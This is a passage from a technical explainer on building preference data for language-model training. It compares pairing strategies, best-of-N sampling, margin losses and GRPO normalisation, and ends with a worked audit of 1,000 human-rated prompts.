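| Llama-3-8B, base | 16.8 | 19.1 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 43.1 | 48.1 | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.9 | 19.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 33.5 | 34.2 | 19.8 | 17.5 |

Pairs with similar ratings did badly, whether both ratings were high or both were low. Pairing the highest-rated response with one rated two standard deviations below the mean worked better than pairing it with the lowest-rated response for all four models, although the gain for the instruction-tuned Mistral is small enough to be chance.

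Xiao and colleagues conclude that a large gap matters. Their full results for the instruction-tuned Llama model suggest that it matters only up to a point. With the chosen response fixed at two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was 34.6% with a rejected response one standard deviation lower, 47.8% with one two lower, and 48.2% with one four lower. Doubling the gap from two to four therefore added almost nothing. Raising both responses together added much more. The gap was two standard deviations in each of these three cases:

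- mean over two below: 38.8%
- one above over one below: 43.7%
- two above over mean: 47.8%

So the quality of the chosen response, compared with the model's other responses to the same prompt, mattered as well as the gap.

It is less clear why the lowest response makes a poor partner. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 is about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, not much lower than the partner that worked. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss. The lowest response might also have an obvious defect, such as breaking off halfway, that the model rarely produces anyway.

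Their own method rejects the lowest-scoring of five random responses and chooses the best of all the responses. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but with normal scores it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. This seems to do little harm, because rejected responses one standard deviation below the mean worked nearly as well for the Llama models. With 400 responses per prompt, the method reached 49.1%, against 42.0% for choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest. But an earlier paper had reported 48.2% for highest over lowest with only five responses per prompt. Sampling eighty times as many responses therefore gained less than one point on this measure, and between two and three points on two others.

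A project with four human ratings per prompt can't follow the advice literally, because no rating in a set of four can be more than √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations from the mean. The experiment is a reason not to keep adding responses just to find a worse one, but it doesn't count against pairing the best of four with the worst.

### How many candidates to draw

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies data in which a developer draws N responses, marks the best as chosen and picks another as rejected. It reports that the best N for reward models depends on how many labels a project can afford.

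Their analysis is simplest if the developer draws the rejected response separately. Let F be the fraction of all possible responses that are no better than response A, and F′ the same fraction for response B. When there are many possible responses, the score difference that training aims for is approximately

(N − 1) · log(F / F′)

For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, this is 0.59 with N = 2 and 8.8 with N = 16. If the two are paired, the better one is chosen 64% of the time with N = 2 and almost always with N = 16. A larger N thus makes the labels more clear-cut, but it also removes comparisons between weaker responses. The best of two responses falls below the median a quarter of the time, while the best of 16 does so with a probability of 1 in 65,536, so the data would contain almost no examples of a mediocre response being chosen over a bad one.

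Pukdee and colleagues tested this on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an existing reward model supplying the labels. A reward model trained on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. The first used a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. Large N therefore suits projects that pay people for labels, and small N suits projects with cheap automatic labels. On artificial data with very many labels, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points, but this didn't happen on the UltraFeedback prompts.

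In Pukdee and colleagues' tests, pairing the best response with the worst did no harm, and it helped when there were few labels. This result is compatible with the decline Xiao and colleagues found, because the setups differed. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models instead of language models, drew far fewer candidate responses, and took their labels from the same reward model that defined the right answer, so the labels contained no mistakes.

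They also varied the mix of candidate responses, with N = 4. For a safety dataset, adding more low-scored responses raised the reward model's accuracy, while adding more high-scored ones lowered it substantially. More high-scored responses also lowered accuracy for school mathematics. They suggest that a reward model learns best when many candidates fall between the responses it will later have to tell apart. For example, a safety reward model won't learn to recognise a harmful answer from four excellent ones.

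### Margins for wide gaps and for narrow ones

Instead of choosing pairs, a developer can keep them all and use the margin loss tested on HelpSteer2-Preference, −log σ(d − m), with a different margin m for each pair. If d is the current score difference, the strength with which a pair changes the scores is

σ(m − d)

Without a margin, the ordinary loss gives a push of 0.48 to a pair with d = 0.1 and 0.02 to a pair with d = 4, so it already concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet separated. Two methods from 2025 change this in opposite directions. The table uses invented margins that average 1.

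| Rule | Push on a pair with d = 0.1 | Push on a pair with d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same margin for both (1 and 1) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Larger margin for the wide pair (0.5 and 1.5) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Larger margin for the narrow pair (1.5 and 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give a larger margin to pairs with a large score difference. They treat a small difference as a sign that the label may be wrong. In their example, two sensible tips for relieving stress, hiking and stretching, score 0.9 and 0.8, so a model should not learn much from their order. Advice to get drunk scores 0.1, so the model can safely learn to rank it below the other two. Added to SimPO, a variant of DPO, their method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.1% to 39.0% for a Qwen model and by 6.5 points for a Mistral model.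 The Qwen model's unadjusted win rate rose by only one point.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger margins to pairs with similar texts and a small score difference. They take a small difference as a sign that the reward model has not learned the preference, and a large one as a sign that it has and that further training on the pair only encourages overfitting. They report better results than earlier reward models on data both like and unlike the training data.

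The two sets of results don't directly conflict, because one comes from training language models and the other from training reward models, with different baselines. The advice conflicts because a small gap can have more than one cause. Suppose one person rates two answers 92 and 90, and the answer rated 90 gives a wrong date. If four other readers all prefer the answer with the right date, the pair is narrow but reliable, and a larger margin makes sense. If they split two against two, a larger margin trains the model on noise. Neither method can distinguish these cases using only the model's scores, but several human judgments of the same pair can.

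A third method, from *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), weights each pair by its Anchor Gap, which is how much the pair's score difference shrinks after a small change to the model's parameters. The change is made in the direction that most reduces the average score difference across a batch of pairs. Pairs with a large Anchor Gap get less weight. A pair rated 90 and 10 can have a small Anchor Gap, so the method doesn't reduce a pair's weight just because its ratings are far apart.

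When Cho and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some pairs, those pairs tended to have larger Anchor Gaps. With 20% of labels reversed at random, a Mistral model trained with their method scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for SimPO and 27.4% for a method designed for noisy labels, a negligible difference in the latter case. Their method had a clearer advantage in a smaller model when the wrong labels systematically favoured shorter responses, which is closer to how real annotators make mistakes. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong in this way, the method designed for noisy labels was less accurate than ordinary DPO, while theirs remained the most accurate.

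All these margins depend on a model's own scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes showing people two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger, which requires no rating scale. The weaker pair's score difference then becomes the margin for the stronger pair. For example, an annotator might say that the preference for refusing to give out a home address over giving it is stronger than the preference for one question about running over another.

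One way to choose which preferences to compare is to have each appear equally often as the stronger one. This raised accuracy on unseen pairs by about 8 points over the best alternative, which is surprising because one alternative used the true rating gaps as margins. Another way is to pick two preferences at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others serves as the stronger one nine times as often as a preference stronger than only 10%. Training then concentrates on clear cases. Accuracy was lower, but the trained model wrote better responses.

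The first version's extra accuracy came from weak preferences, while its accuracy on strong ones fell. A reward model can evidently improve on the usual test while getting worse at the distinctions that matter most for writing. Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels in these tests from existing UltraFeedback scores, so the labels don't include the mistakes people would make when comparing two pairs on unrelated subjects.

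### Dividing by the spread of a set

Group-based reinforcement learning uses a whole set of responses instead of a pair. In its best-known form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The training signal for response i, called its advantage, is its score standardised within the set:

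A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is its score, and r̄ and s are the set's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table treats ratings as if they were the scores.

| Scores | Advantages | Without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|
| 88, 90, 92, 94 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| 10, 35, 65, 90 | −1.32, −0.50, 0.50, 1.32 | −40, −15, 15, 40 |
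| 90, 90, 90, 91 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 |
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two sets give nearly the same training signal, although the quality gaps in the second are more than ten times as large. In the third set, a one-point difference produces a strong signal where there would otherwise be none. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only their order. The advantages are −1 and 1 whether the scores are 92 and 94 or 10 and 90.

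Dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when small differences in score are mostly noise. If four responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are about 2 points, dividing turns those errors into advantages as large as those of a set with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the noise.

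Leaving the division out in such cases worked better in several experiments. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this improved both the quality and variety of responses when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division on open-ended tasks. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that training was more stable without it when most of the scores were close together, as happens with easy prompts.

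Removing the division isn't always safe, though. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, average accuracy was about the same (29.3% instead of 30.2%), but the share of responses in the correct format fell from 76% to 0%. These are averages over five runs, so a single failed run doesn't explain the drop. The result may be particular to training with several rewards at once, but it is a reason to test the change before relying on it.

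Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect when answers are either right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is √[k(G − k)] / G, in the notation of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). In a group of eight, a single right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four right answers gets 1. Without division, the values are 0.875 and 0.5. Dividing therefore gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems, which a developer may want.

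If all scores are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. Others add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantage is still zero, whatever the shared score. Four perfect answers therefore have the same effect on training as four terrible ones.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when a model trains only on sets of answers that are all correct or all wrong. It used 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had answered either correctly in all 512 attempts or wrongly in all 512. The advantages vanished in training, leaving mainly the penalty for drifting from the original model. All-correct sets become common as a model improves. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers will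 be entirely correct.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for groups of responses with equal scores. One method draws new groups to replace them, another predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts, and a third builds a training signal from how uncertain the model was about each piece of text. Replacing or skipping saves computing time, but it treats a prompt the model always fails like one it has mastered, so a team should count the two kinds separately.

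Human ratings on a slider rarely match exactly, so bunched sets more often have the opposite problem, in which tiny rating differences count as much in training as large ones.

### An audit of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a project has 1,000 prompts, and one person has rated four responses to each on a slider from 1 to 100. The first step is to sort these sets of four by how high the ratings are and how widely they vary.

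| Group | Range | Mean | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched low | 10 or less | below 30 | 80 |
| Bunched in the middle | 10 or less | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| Bunched high | 10 or less | above 70 | 180 |
| Wide | 40 or more | any | 450 |
| In between | 11 to 39 | any | 250 |

The cut-offs are a matter of judgment. With a maximum range of 5 instead of 10, the three bunched groups shrink to 35, 28 and 80 sets, so the team reports both versions. Of the 40 sets in the middle, 25 consist of four ratings of exactly 50. The raters probably never moved those sliders, so the team collects these ratings again.

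**Re-rating a sample.** The team draws 25 sets at random from each of the bunched-low, bunched-high and wide groups. Four new people rate every response without knowing which group its set came from, for a total of 1,200 ratings. Based on the reliability Broukhim and colleagues measured for text, an average of four ratings is more than twice as reliable as a single rating. Because the team selected sets with extreme ratings, the low sets will probably come back somewhat higher and the high sets somewhat lower, even if the original raters were neither harsh nor generous.

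The new average is still below 30 in 15 of the 25 sampled sets whose ratings were bunched low. This suggests that about 48 of the 80 sets are actually poor, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 33 to 63. For the other ten sets, the team checks the original rater's other ratings before changing anything.

For the poor sets, the team first draws more responses, preferably from a stronger model. If each response has a 5% chance of being acceptable, four responses include at least one acceptable response 19% of the time, and twenty do so 64% of the time. If twenty attempts at a prompt produce nothing usable, more sampling is unlikely to be worth the money, and a person can edit the best draft or write a new answer instead. Pukdee and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that changing the candidates changes what a reward model learns, although they didn't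 test prompts that every model fails. The recommendation to use human edits rests on judgment. A reward model trained on them may learn to recognise human writing instead of better answers. Having people edit some of the rejected responses too would make human writing a less reliable sign of the preferred answer.

For the sets whose ratings bunched at the high end, the new raters also compare the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one. All four pick the same winner in 8 of the 25 sets, when about three would be expected by chance, so some of the sets contain a real difference that the slider ratings didn't show. For those, the team can ask about one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy, or pay for more raters. Where the raters split, it makes more sense to write harder prompts on the same subject. All three suggestions are judgment calls, because the training experiments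 varied candidates, labels and margins but not the criteria or the number of raters. Paying for more raters is also the most expensive option, since a gap of two points can take thousands of labels to confirm.

The team keeps the original high sets, although they add little to training on pairs. The sets show which prompts the model already handles well, and they are useful for a reward model that learns the level of ratings.

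New raters prefer the original favourite in 21 of the 25 **wide** sets they rated, so most of these labels are sound. But the longest response got the top rating in 220 of the 450 wide sets, compared with about 112 expected if length were unrelated to ratings. Two studies give reason to check what the top-rated responses have in common. Models learned surface patterns from the strongest pairs in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study tended to rate longer responses higher.

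Longer responses may win because raters favor length or because they answer more of the question. To find out which, an editor shortens 30 of the long winners without removing any information, and new raters compare each one with the original loser. If the shortened versions still win, the team can keep the labels. If many of them lose, the team adds pairs of similar length, and also pairs with similar headings and lists if those predict the winner, though this remedy is based on judgment.

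Some sets are wide only because one response is broken. A set rated 90, 88, 85 and 2 yields six pairs, three of which teach the model to avoid the same failure. The team keeps one of those three. Xiao and colleagues' results with the lowest-scored responses offer some support for this choice, but they come from sets of 200 responses scored by a reward model, so applying it to sets of four human ratings is also mostly a matter of judgment.

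Finally, the team trains one reward model on the original data and one on the revised data, and tests both on pairs labelled by several people. It reports accuracy separately for narrow and wide pairs, and has people compare responses from language models trained with each reward model. Chittepu and colleagues' trade-off is the reason for both checks, since a gain on narrow pairs can raise overall accuracy while the responses get worse.
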